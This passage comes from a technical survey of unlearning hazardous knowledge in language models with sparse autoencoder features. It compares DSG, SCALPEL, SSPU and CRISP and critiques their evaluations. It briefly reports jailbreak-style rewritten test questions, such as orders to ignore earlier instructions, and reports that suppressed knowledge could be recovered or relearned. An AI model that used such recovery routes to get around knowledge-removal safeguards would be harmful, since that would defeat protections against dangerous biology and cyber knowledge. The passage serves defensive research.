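where $u_j$ measures how strongly the output responds to the feature and $\sigma$ is a fixed noise level. The unknown $u_j$ cancels when the ratio compares one feature on two sets of text. It doesn't cancel in the final ranking, which compares different features. A feature with a large $F$ could still have little influence on the answer. The formula also describes zeroing, which had no noticeable effect in the test on the bat question, whereas Muhamed and colleagues clamp features as low as −500.

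### Deciding for each input

Farrell and colleagues' clamp applies whenever a selected feature is active, even if a history question mentions a virus only once. Muhamed and colleagues' method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), looks at the whole input before it changes anything:

1. For each Wikipedia passage in the retain set, compute the share $\rho$ of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
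2. Set a threshold that 95% of these passages do not exceed.
3. For each new input, compute $\rho$. If it is above the threshold, clamp all the selected features at every token. Otherwise, leave the input alone.

Suppose the threshold is 10%. A 100-token biology question with 30 active tokens has a $\rho$ of 30%, so DSG intervenes. A history question of the same length with two active tokens has a $\rho$ of 2%, so DSG leaves it unchanged, although Farrell and colleagues' rule would have altered those two tokens.

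A threshold set on long passages also works on short questions if it uses a share rather than a count. Muhamed and colleagues measured how far the distributions for Wikipedia and MMLU differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.38 for shares and 0.88 for counts. The difference between Wikipedia and WMDP's biology questions, which should be large, was 0.90 for shares and 0.41 for counts.

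The DSG paper also proves that no other rule with the same false alarm rate would catch more forget text, provided that the odds that a text is forget text depend only on $\rho$ and never fall as it rises. Real text may not meet this condition. A question about a routine vaccine and one about making a virus more dangerous could have the same $\rho$, and DSG would then treat them alike.

DSG's best setting for biology sets 20 features to −500 at every token. If the features were inactive beforehand and their directions were perpendicular, this would move the running state by $500\times\sqrt{20}\approx2{,}240$. By comparison, the best RMU setting in the same experiments used a target vector of length 400. With a change this large, feature selection may matter mainly for recognizing the topic.

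### Results for forgetting, utility and repeated requests

Muhamed and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on questions that it answers correctly in every ordering of the options. There are 522 such questions in WMDP's biology part and 305 in four MMLU subjects, so the original model scores 100% on both sets. For each method, they report the settings that made the model forget the most while keeping at least 99% accuracy on MMLU.

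| Method | WMDP-Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NPO | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 |

DSG's lead is unlikely to come from extra tuning, since the listed settings allow 48 combinations for DSG, 150 for the older clamp and 280 for RMU. However, the search for RMU fixed the target layer at 3, and RMU might have done better with a different layer.

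*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against pooling scores on selected questions like these with full-benchmark accuracy. If both unlearned models guessed on the remaining 751 questions, they would score about 35% with RMU and 27% with DSG over all 1,273 questions, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8.

The evidence on utility is much weaker. A limit of 99% on 305 questions allows three wrong answers, so the methods in the table differ by only one or two answers. None of the four subjects is close to virology, yet Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearning does most of its damage near the target topic. A rule triggered by the share of biology-related tokens could easily block ordinary questions about viruses. DSG also raised the model's score in a test of general conversation from 7.36 to 7.78, which is hard to explain because the intervention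 should rarely apply to ordinary conversation.

Muhamed and colleagues measured the effects of feature selection and the decision rule separately. With plain clamps of equal strength, their feature selection lowered WMDP accuracy by 8% more on average than ranking by frequency did. Plain clamps stronger than 100 made the model unlearn the biology but also lowered its MMLU accuracy, and adding the decision rule kept MMLU above 99%. The decision rule therefore helps mainly by allowing a much stronger clamp.

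DSG was also tested on repeated unlearning requests using MUSE. The model was fine-tuned on BBC news, then asked to forget four separate batches of articles, one after another. One version of DSG updated its feature scores with each new batch and selected features again. Another selected features for each batch separately and used all of them together. Both versions continued to forget the requested articles well and preserved knowledge of the retained ones, while methods that change the weights did worse with each request. DSG has an advantage here because every request starts from the same weights, so damage from earlier training cannot build up.

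Forgetting a single batch of news was less complete than the biology results suggest. DSG reduced the model's score on questions about the forgotten articles from 29.5 to 0.4, and on questions about retained articles only from 26.8 to 25.7. But the score for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word fell only from 21.2 to 11.8. RMU reduced the score on questions about the forgotten articles only to 26.6, but it reduced word-for-word copying slightly more than DSG, to 9.6.

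### Sensitivity to the settings

DSG tolerates a fairly wide range of settings on the biology questions:

| Setting | What Muhamed and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 20 worked best. With 10, forgetting was sometimes incomplete, and 30 began to harm utility at strong clamps. |
| Clamping strength | Most forgetting had occurred by −25. With 10 or 20 features, results were stable from −100 to −500. |
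| Decision threshold | The 90th to 95th percentile worked best. Higher thresholds missed hazardous questions, and lower ones did more harm to utility. |
| Amount of text | Results held up with 20% to 80% of the forget and retain sets, but worsened below 20%. |

A few features were also enough in other experiments. Farrell and colleagues got their best results with 10, and Khoriaty and colleagues' best versions used 5 and 10. Clamping strength matters more without a decision rule, because every false alarm then adds to the damage.

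Muhamed and colleagues also selected features without any forget or retain text, by searching automatic labels for "Biology" and taking the 20 most relevant. This method outperformed RMU and the older clamp. But they had no retain text for setting the threshold, so they tried nine values. The best threshold was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, and a developer without test questions would have no obvious way to choose among the nine.

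All of these methods depend on the SAE as well as the selection rule. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and trained more than 200 SAEs. Their unlearning test applies Farrell and colleagues' frequency rule to each SAE with 16 combinations of settings: a retain threshold of 0.1% or 1%, 10 or 20 features, and a clamp of −25, −50, −100 or −200. The score comes from the lowest WMDP accuracy among the combinations that keep at least 99% on MMLU. *AbsTopK* (2025) has since used the same test to evaluate a new type of SAE.

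Layer depth had the clearest effect, with unlearning working best at earlier layers. Karvonen and colleagues tested ready-made SAEs from *Gemma Scope* at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. At the deepest layers tested, 19 in the 2B model and 31 in the 9B model, unlearning scores were near zero at every SAE width from 16,000 to 1 million features. Widening an SAE therefore does not make unlearning work at a late layer, at least when the researcher clamps only 10 or 20 features. A wider SAE often splits one topic across many narrow features, so 20 of them may cover less of the topic than 20 features from a smaller SAE.

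Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstructed activations better were not reliably better for unlearning. The basic ReLU design had the worst reconstruction of the seven designs tested but performed about as well as the others on unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features per token as a compromise across all their tests, not as the best range for unlearning. Farrell and colleagues used an SAE with about 59 active features per token, and Muhamed and colleagues used one with 142. Both SAEs were at layer 3 and had 16,000 features. Neither study varied width or sparsity systematically.

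The unlearning scores are also rather coarse. With about 300 MMLU questions, one extra mistake can push a combination below 99% and remove it from the comparison.

### Training features to separate forget from retain data

The selection rules so far choose among features from SAEs that researchers trained only to reconstruct activations with few active features. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that this training neglects narrow targets. Under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error is

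$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s contribution to the activations and $C_j$ is the share of it that the SAE captures. Suppose general language has $E=329$ and the target has $E=1$. Capturing 1% more of general language reduces the error by 3.29, while capturing the entire target reduces it by only 1. Training would favor general language.

Zehavi and colleagues obtained the 329 in a small Qwen model by comparing the three strongest directions in retain and Wikipedia activations with the three strongest left in forget activations after removing the first three. Removing the strongest directions guarantees some drop, but they report a far larger gap than under a random split of the same data.

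Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss to SAE training. It starts with TOFU's invented authors and makes many reworded versions of the facts about each one. For each token from a forget author, let $A^+$ measure its similarity to other tokens about the same author, and $A^-$ its similarity to retain and Wikipedia tokens. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{A^+}{A^++A^-},$$

so training makes the SAE's codes similar within an author and different from the background. SCALPEL also divides the features into a shared block and a target block, and only features in the target block are candidates for suppression. It selects those with a high ratio of average activation on the author to average activation on the background, after adjusting for the length of each feature's direction.

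At run time, SCALPEL subtracts each selected feature's contribution, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. A strength of 1 is the same as zeroing the feature, and higher values push it below zero. The search for the best strength started with 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so every nonzero starting value went further than zeroing.

Contrastive training produced much more selective features in the Qwen model. The average ratio for the top five features was 1.9 with a standard SAE, 4.0 with a single-block contrastive SAE, and 24.5 with SCALPEL. The next table gives each method's best score during tuning. The score is the average probability of correct answers about authors to keep minus the probability of correct answers about authors to forget.

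| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SCALPEL | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Zehavi and colleagues fixed the settings and repeated the procedure five times. Contrastive SAEs again clearly beat the standard SAE and were competitive with RMU and gradient difference. In Qwen, SCALPEL's features were six times as selective as those of the single-block version, but its tuning score was no better. Although some selectivity evidently helps a great deal, increasing it further may not improve unlearning.

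The comparison may exaggerate the weakness of standard SAEs, because every SAE in it took its input from the fourth-last layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that standard SAEs at late layers of Gemma 2 were useless for unlearning biology, so an earlier layer might have been a fairer test. The earlier methods can also use ready-made SAEs, whereas SCALPEL requires new training with reworded text for each new forget set.

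Zehavi and colleagues did not test hazardous biology, where the problem is somewhat different. Ready-made SAEs have features for viruses and infections that rarely fire on general text, but these features do not separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Contrastive training could address this if the retain examples were papers on ordinary virology. Testing whether the model kept that knowledge would require questions on ordinary virology too.

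## Turning selected features into weight changes

Clamping SAE features changes the running state after the model's weights have computed it and leaves the weights unchanged. The clamped state can still hold enough information to recover the original answers. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports recovering the right answer in all 91 cases where a clamp had changed the model's answer to a hazardous biology question.

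Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, deliberately leave the weights unchanged and treat unlearning as access control. But a developer who plans to release the weights has to change them first.

The most direct way to use the selected features is to edit the weights without training. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that rewrites MLP vectors as combinations of SAE features, deletes the unwanted features, and puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model. The methods SSPU and CRISP instead use the selected features to guide training.

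### Two sets of features, two subspaces

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* introduces SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning) and argues that earlier work had picked an SAE layer, such as layer 7, without enough evidence. The researchers tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. At each layer, they chose 10, 50 or 100 features using WMDP's cybersecurity texts, suppressed them at run time, and measured accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. Averaged over the three feature counts, accuracy fell most at layer 3 and less at each deeper layer, so they used layer 3 from then on.

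The next step is to rank the layer's features by average squared activation on the forget set. The top set contains the $K$ highest-ranked features among those with a high forget-to-retain ratio. The bottom set contains the $K$ lowest-ranked features, regardless of ratio. Labels in the top set concern cyber threats and encryption, but also national security and technology in general. Labels in the bottom set include profits, food, churches and the name "Jones". Several others concern program code, such as API requests and data structure definitions, so the bottom set is closer to cybersecurity than its ranking suggests.

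QR decomposition then turns each set's decoder directions into perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace. Suppose two top features point along $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8,0)$. QR keeps the first, subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first, and rescales the remainder to length 1, which gives $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. If the bottom set has only one feature, pointing along $(0.6,0,0.8)$, QR leaves it unchanged because it already has length 1.

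### SSPU's three loss terms

SSPU trains one of the MLP matrices, the up-projection, in layers 1 to 3. Leaving out the averages over tokens, its loss is

$$L=\lVert h_f-c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_r-h_r^0\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_p\big\lVert(I-UU^{\top})(p-p_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

The first term pushes the state $h_f$ on forget text toward a target vector $c$, as in RMU. Unlike RMU, SSPU obtains $c$ by projecting a random vector onto the bottom subspace and then rescaling it to length 200. The second term is RMU's retain loss, which keeps the state $h_r$ on Wikipedia text close to the original state $h_r^0$.

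The third term penalizes weight changes outside the top subspace. Here $p-p_0$ is the change in a weight matrix, and $U$ holds the perpendicular vectors of the top subspace. Multiplying by $I-UU^{\top}$ removes the part of the change that lies in that subspace. In the toy example, the top subspace covers the first two coordinates, so a weight change of $(3,4,5)$ leaves $(0,0,5)$ and the penalty is $25\lambda$. The up-projection takes the running state as input, so the aim is to change how neurons respond to cybersecurity directions and keep their responses to everything else the same.

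There is a problem with the target vector. The published algorithm draws a new random vector for every batch, whereas the original RMU keeps one vector throughout training. If the random vectors are equally likely to point in opposite directions, they average out to zero, and the expected first term is

$$\lVert h_f\rVert^2+200^2.$$

This is smallest when $h_f$ is zero. As written, the algorithm therefore shrinks the state on forget text and does not move it into the bottom subspace. The researchers' code may draw the vector only once, which would avoid the problem.

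### Results on Gemma and Llama

Besides MMLU, the researchers measured retention with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The clamp in the table suppresses one feature about cyber threats.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
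| | Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| | NPO | 28.2 | 52.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| | RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| | SAE clamp | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 46.0 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| | Gradient ascent | 35.0 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 2.8 |
| | NPO | 34.1 | 59.0 | 52.3 | 2.9 |
| | RMU | 26.2 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| | SAE clamp | 34.6 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
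| | SSPU | 26.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 23.4 |

Gemma forgot the most with SSPU and kept nearly all of its other abilities. Llama kept far more of its abilities with SSPU than with RMU, but still lost 70% of its math score. The researchers tested hazardous biology only on Gemma, and the results were similar to those on cybersecurity. SSPU reached 26.2% against RMU's 29.5%, and its MMLU score was 1.7 points lower.

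The paper's main claim is that SSPU lowers Gemma's cybersecurity accuracy by 3.22 points more than RMU. SSPU's 23.9% is within the range expected from guessing on this test, which would average 25%. RMU's 27.1% is about two standard errors above that average, so RMU may have left a little knowledge behind. The gap between the two scores is probably more than sampling error, because its standard error would be about 1.4 points even if the two models' answers were unrelated. But about a third of the gap lies below 25%, where a lower score is not evidence of more forgetting. The researchers also used only one random seed, and repeating the training could easily change either score by a point or two.

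They also claim that SSPU raises average utility by 2.88% over RMU, but the three retention scores in the table give an average gain of 1.1 points, or 2.2% of RMU's average.

A further test used questions rewritten as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, orders to ignore earlier instructions, and short stories. SSPU stayed at or below 25% on all four versions, while the clamped model scored between 33% and 42%. The highest of the clamped model's scores exceeds the unedited model's 37.6% on the plain questions. Without the unedited model's score on the rewritten versions, it is hard to say how much knowledge the rewriting recovered.

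### Doubts about layer 3

The layer sweep measured only forgetting, using the same test questions that later supplied the results. This is a serious weakness because, as the table shows, clamping one feature at layer 3 removed 61% of Gemma's above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity and 66% on MMLU, so it damaged general knowledge at least as much as cybersecurity knowledge. The two zeros suggest that the model could no longer write usable answers. If suppression had similar effects throughout the sweep, layer 3 may have come first because disturbing the model there does the most general damage. MMLU scores for the other five layers would show whether this is true, but the researchers report only the cybersecurity scores.

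Layer 3 could also benefit from being early in the model, where the running state is shorter. A push of the same length is relatively larger there, as in the RMU sweep with a fixed coefficient.

It is also unclear how the sweep changed the features. The preprint of *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* describes adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the running state. The published version describes a clamp that applies only where the feature is active, yet it reports the same Gemma scores. The preprint's method would change the running state at every token, including in math problems, which could explain the zeros on GSM8K. When Khoriaty and colleagues clamped five features of the base version of the model to −300, it lost only two points on four MMLU subjects. The preprint reports that SSPU's baseline, at a strength of −500, lowers MMLU to 25.1%,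 which is no better than guessing.

Layer 3 may still have been a good choice. Karvonen and colleagues also found that early layers of Gemma 2 worked best for unlearning biology, counting only settings that kept at least 99% accuracy on their MMLU questions. But they clamped features, whereas SSPU trains weights, and the best layer for clamping may not be the best target layer for training. The SSPU researchers did not train at any other layer.

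### How much the subspaces contribute

The method does not ensure that the bottom subspace is orthogonal (perpendicular) to every forget-related direction, although the researchers describe it that way. QR runs on the top and bottom sets separately, so it only makes vectors perpendicular to others in the same set. In the toy example, a push of length 10 along the bottom direction $(0.6,0,0.8)$ moves the state by 6 along the first top direction.

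The overlap could be large. SSPU used 1,024 features on Gemma, whose running state has 2,304 dimensions. If each set has 1,024 features and the subspaces are oriented at random, on average 44% of the target's squared length lies in the top subspace. For a target of length 200, this is a push of about 133 along directions the target was meant to avoid. If the 1,024 features are split evenly between the two sets, the average share is 22%. Real SAE directions are not random, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Subtracting each bottom direction's component in the top subspace before QR would remove the overlap.

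The researchers' own tests on Llama suggest that the subspaces matter less than the weight penalty. With $K=100$ features, varying $\lambda$ gave these scores:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| 0.0001 | 23.9 | 47.2 |
| 0.001 | 29.3 | 63.6 |
| 0.01 | 41.4 | 65.4 |

Without the penalty, SSPU damaged the model as badly as RMU did, even though its target still came from the bottom subspace. The penalty protects MMLU scores, but the choice of exempted features hardly matters, because a subspace from 100 features covers only 2.4% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's running state. The penalty is therefore almost the same as an ordinary penalty on any change to the weights, which requires no SAE. Adding that ordinary penalty to RMU would be the natural control.

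On Gemma, the penalty made little difference. MMLU was 54.8% without it and 55.8% with it, and cybersecurity accuracy stayed near 25%. The choice of target could explain why the cybersecurity score was lower than RMU's, but so could variation between training runs.

RMU had only one setting in this comparison, with the same layers, target length and retain weight as SSPU. Using the same layers is fair for isolating the effect of SSPU's additions, but it doesn't show that SSPU beats RMU at RMU's best layer. SSPU also had more tuning. Its scores in the main Llama results are identical to those for $K=500$ in a sweep over the number of features, and that sweep used the same test questions.

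RMU's collapse on Llama seems to result from poor settings. When *CRISP* tuned RMU over 200 configurations on the base version of the same Llama model, cybersecurity unlearning left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 61.2%. However, the tuned RMU removed less knowledge, with cybersecurity accuracy falling only from 41.0% to 33.7%.

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) compared selected features with random ones, a control that SSPU lacks. They used LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked words over several steps. They selected 64 cybersecurity features at each of three layers, used QR decomposition to find the subspace spanned by the features' directions, and trained the model to reduce the part of its hidden state in that subspace. They then repeated the training with 64 random features from the same SAE, and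 again with 64 random directions.

| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

At this strength, selected features caused more forgetting than random directions, but random directions still caused about two-thirds as much. The selected features also lowered MMLU more. At two other strengths where MMLU was equal, selected features were only 1.2 points ahead of random directions on cybersecurity, and the 95% interval included zero. This suggests that selection mostly increases forgetting and MMLU loss together, and does little to improve the trade-off between them.

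The model in this table also returned an empty answer to about 90% of 100 cybersecurity prompts, whether the weight change used selected features or random directions. Its low multiple-choice accuracy doesn't reveal this failure to write, because the score only compares the probabilities of four letters.

Seo and Kim also point out that such methods choose features by one measure and use them by another. They select features by their encoder activations, but training acts on the features' directions in the running state. The state can have a large component along a feature's direction even when the feature is off. On held-out text, the selected features were more active on cybersecurity text than on general text at the early, middle and late stages of writing. But at the early and middle stages, a larger share of the state's squared length lay along their directions on general text than on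 cybersecurity text. SSPU uses feature directions in the same way and could have the same problem.

Narrow targets would make such overlaps worse. Zehavi and colleagues argue that subspaces of decoder directions suit broad topics that are easy to separate, such as cybersecurity, but not a single fictional author whose activations overlap heavily with those of authors who are not being unlearned.

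### Removing one Harry Potter feature

A small student project on Gemma 2 2B measured side effects at different depths, which SSPU's layer sweep did not. It removed one feature related to Harry Potter at layer 3, 20 or 25 (the last layer). GPT-4 then rated the model's completions of a set of prompts from 0 to 1 for familiarity with the books. Lower prediction error means the model predicts text better.

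| Feature removed | Familiarity | Error on web text | Error on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 |

Familiarity fell by about 95% at every depth, so forgetting alone gave no reason to prefer one layer. The last layer, layer 25, did the least damage to predictions on web text, contrary to what SSPU's choice of layer 3 would suggest. On Wikipedia text, however, layer 3 was slightly better than layer 25.

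This is weak evidence for late layers. The project used a different, hand-picked feature at each layer, and the label on the layer 3 feature refers to Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. The damage is also suspiciously large for the removal of one feature. It may come from replacing the running state with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which Zehavi and colleagues found harmful in their experiments even before they removed any features. The project could have tested this by running the model with the SAE attached and no feature removed. The original familiarity score was also low, so almost any disturbance could have brought it close to zero.

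### How CRISP selects and suppresses features

*CRISP* (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections) avoids relying on a single SAE layer. It selects features at every second layer over a wide range and trains the model to stop activating them on forget text. At each chosen layer, it computes two quantities for every feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i=n_i^{f}-n_i^{r},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{A_i^{f}}{A_i^{r}+\varepsilon}.$$

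Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, $A_i$ is the sum of its activations, and $f$ and $r$ stand for the forget and retain sets. CRISP takes the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$ and keeps those whose $\rho_i$ is at least 3.

Suppose a feature for scientific writing is active on 9,000 forget tokens and 5,000 retain tokens, and a feature for viruses is active on 3,000 forget tokens and 200 retain tokens. The differences are 4,000 and 2,800, so the writing feature ranks higher. If all activations are equally strong, the forget-to-retain activation ratios are 1.8 and 15, and CRISP drops the writing feature but keeps the virus feature. The count difference finds features that are active across much of the forget set, and the ratio removes those that are also common in the retain set.

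The retain set for biology consists of general biology papers, whereas SSPU used Wikipedia text. Using biology papers makes the selection harder but more useful, because a feature has to distinguish virology from other biology to pass the filter.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L=0.01\,\mathbb{E}_f\big[\bar a_S+\lambda\,\bar a\big]+0.99\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\lVert h-h^0\rVert^2\big]+0.01\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\lVert h-h^0\rVert^2\big].$$

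In the first part, $\bar a_S$ is the average activation of the selected features and $\bar a$ is the average over all features in the SAE. The second part keeps the running state on retain text close to the original. The third does the same at the final layer for 20 harmless sentences that a Claude model wrote about the topic, to keep the edited model's writing coherent.

Because of the $\bar a$ term, CRISP also suppresses features it did not select, though more weakly. With 30 selected features, $\lambda=30$ and an SAE of 16,384 features, each selected feature has about 19 times as much weight in the loss as each unselected feature.

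SAE activations can't fall below zero, so training stops suppressing a feature once it turns off. In Farrell and colleagues' tests, however, setting features to zero at run time was not enough for unlearning. CRISP may succeed because it suppresses features at many layers, and because training can turn them off only by changing the computation that produces them.

CRISP changes weights in a much smaller part of the model than the features span. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting for biology suppressed features at layers 4 to 28, but training changed weights only in layers 3 to 9. For Gemma 2 2B, the features came from layers 4 to 14. CRISP selects features automatically, but the researchers chose the updated layers in advance because earlier work had favored early layers. They also compared only two ranges of SAE layers for each model. Their results therefore provide little evidence about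 which depth is best.

### CRISP's results near the target topic

The researchers split the WMDP questions in half and used one half to choose settings and the other to report results. They did the same with MMLU questions on high school and college biology, which served as the near-domain test. Each method had 200 configurations. The comparison includes ELM, which trains a model to treat the unwanted topic like a harmless one. A Claude model rated fluency from 0 to 2 on prompts about topics such as infection and genetics.

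| Model | Method | WMDP-Biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

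CRISP lowered scores on ordinary biology questions by 2.7 points in Llama and 0.8 in Gemma, compared with 9.1 and 6.5 for RMU. It also removed more of the target knowledge than RMU in Llama. In Gemma it removed slightly less, but the difference of 1.9 points on about 640 questions could easily be due to chance. These results are much better evidence of selective forgetting than SSPU's, because the retention questions are close to the target knowledge and were not used to choose the settings.

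The cybersecurity results are less clear. In Llama, CRISP lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4%, while RMU lowered it to 33.7%. But CRISP also lost 2.3 points on MMLU, and RMU lost none. On the near-domain test of high school and college computer science, CRISP scored 53% and RMU scored 55%. Every score on that test is a whole number, which suggests that it had only 100 questions, so the difference would be two answers.

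The researchers emphasize an overall score, the harmonic mean of five measures, on which CRISP beats the other methods by 5 to 34 points in biology. A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one measure is very low. ELM's fluency in Gemma is only 0.14, and raising it to CRISP's 0.92 would shrink the 34-point gap to 9. Forgetting also adds little to the score. For cybersecurity in Gemma, the original model scores 52.6 without unlearning anything, higher than CRISP's 49.0.

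Other parts of the comparison also favor CRISP. RMU was tested only on layers 5 to 7 in both models. CRISP's fluency may come partly from the 20 coherence sentences, which have no counterpart in RMU. The researchers also did not try CRISP's loss with randomly selected features, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the selection rule. On questions about Harry Potter, CRISP removed more knowledge than RMU in both models, but RMU had the higher overall score in Llama.

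MMLU's high school and college biology questions also leave out virology, where accuracy fell to the level of guessing in Li and colleagues' first experiments. Some of the features that CRISP selected have labels about ordinary medical topics, such as vaccines, infections, shingles and the COVID-19 pandemic. Two in Gemma have labels about flowers and financial crises, but the researchers found that the flower feature also responds to text on viral replication, and the financial crisis feature to text on poisoning and terrorism. Testing on MMLU's virology questions would show whether suppressing such features harms medical knowledge.

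CRISP's samples read better than those of the other methods. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the Llama model unlearned with RMU produced a string of disconnected words, while the one unlearned with CRISP continued with a readable account of how viruses use a cell to make proteins. The CRISP sample also shows that the model still knows some virology, which is desirable if the aim is to remove only dangerous details, but it does not show whether those details are gone. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that models unlearned with CRISP regained accuracy within two passes of fine-tuning on related paragraphs that did not contain the answers.

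## Output tracing against fact-lookup layers in unlearning sports facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which weights to train to make a model forget or change the sport an athlete plays in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. They think this is because tracing mostly finds the parts of a model that turn a fact into an answer, and they argue that training should instead change the MLPs that look the fact up.

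The facts concern 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The models are Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

### Two ways to locate a fact

Output tracing is Guo and colleagues' name for any method that scores a part of the model by how much disturbing it changes the final answer. Causal tracing is one such method. Attribution patching is a faster one, which estimates the effect from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the estimate as

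$$\hat\Delta=(a_{\text{corr}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is an activation, with one value on a clean prompt and another on a corrupted prompt. $L$ measures the output, for example as the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, and its gradient comes from the clean run. Estimating the effects for every part of the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, while measuring them directly takes a separate run for each part.

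Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect is the change in activation times the gradient, or $3\times(-0.4)=-1.2$. But if the output levels off as the activation grows, the real effect might be only −0.6. In a small model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in directly measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

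The errors can also be large for factual prompts in models like the ones Guo and colleagues used. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) report the average error for the five parts of each model with the largest real effects. It was 53% of the full range of effects in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B. If unlearning fails in a region chosen by attribution patching, the cause may be inaccurate estimates rather than output tracing itself.

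Fact-lookup localization is meant to find the layers where a fact first becomes readable inside the model. Guo and colleagues train probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the athlete's sport from the running state after each layer. They select the layers over which probe accuracy climbs fastest. These are layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B (28 layers), and layers 2 to 8 in both Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers). During unlearning, they update only the MLPs in those layers.

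### One athlete's name from lookup to answer

When a model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early attention layers bring the first name to the token "Jordan". The early MLPs respond to the full name by adding stored facts about the player, including his sport, to the residual stream at that token. Later attention heads copy the sport to the last token, "of", and the model outputs "basketball". Guo and colleagues call the MLPs' step fact lookup and the later steps attribute extraction.

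An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which step the training changes. Suppose that after lookup the state at "Jordan" has strength 4 along a basketball direction and 1 each along baseball and football. An extraction head halves these values, giving answer scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If training stops the head from passing on the basketball component, the scores become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the model stops giving the right answer. But the state at "Jordan" is still (4, 1, 1). A probe can read the sport from it, a different question may use a different head, and a little retraining only has to repair one head. If training instead changes the lookup MLPs so that the state is (1, 1, 1), later layers can't extract the sport, whatever the format of the question.

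This argument assumes that the model has no other way to retrieve the fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) moved weights between fine-tuned models and found that models can also use the MLPs and attention output weights at the last token to retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. Blocking early lookup might leave such a route open.

### Forgetting on the trained prompt and in a new format

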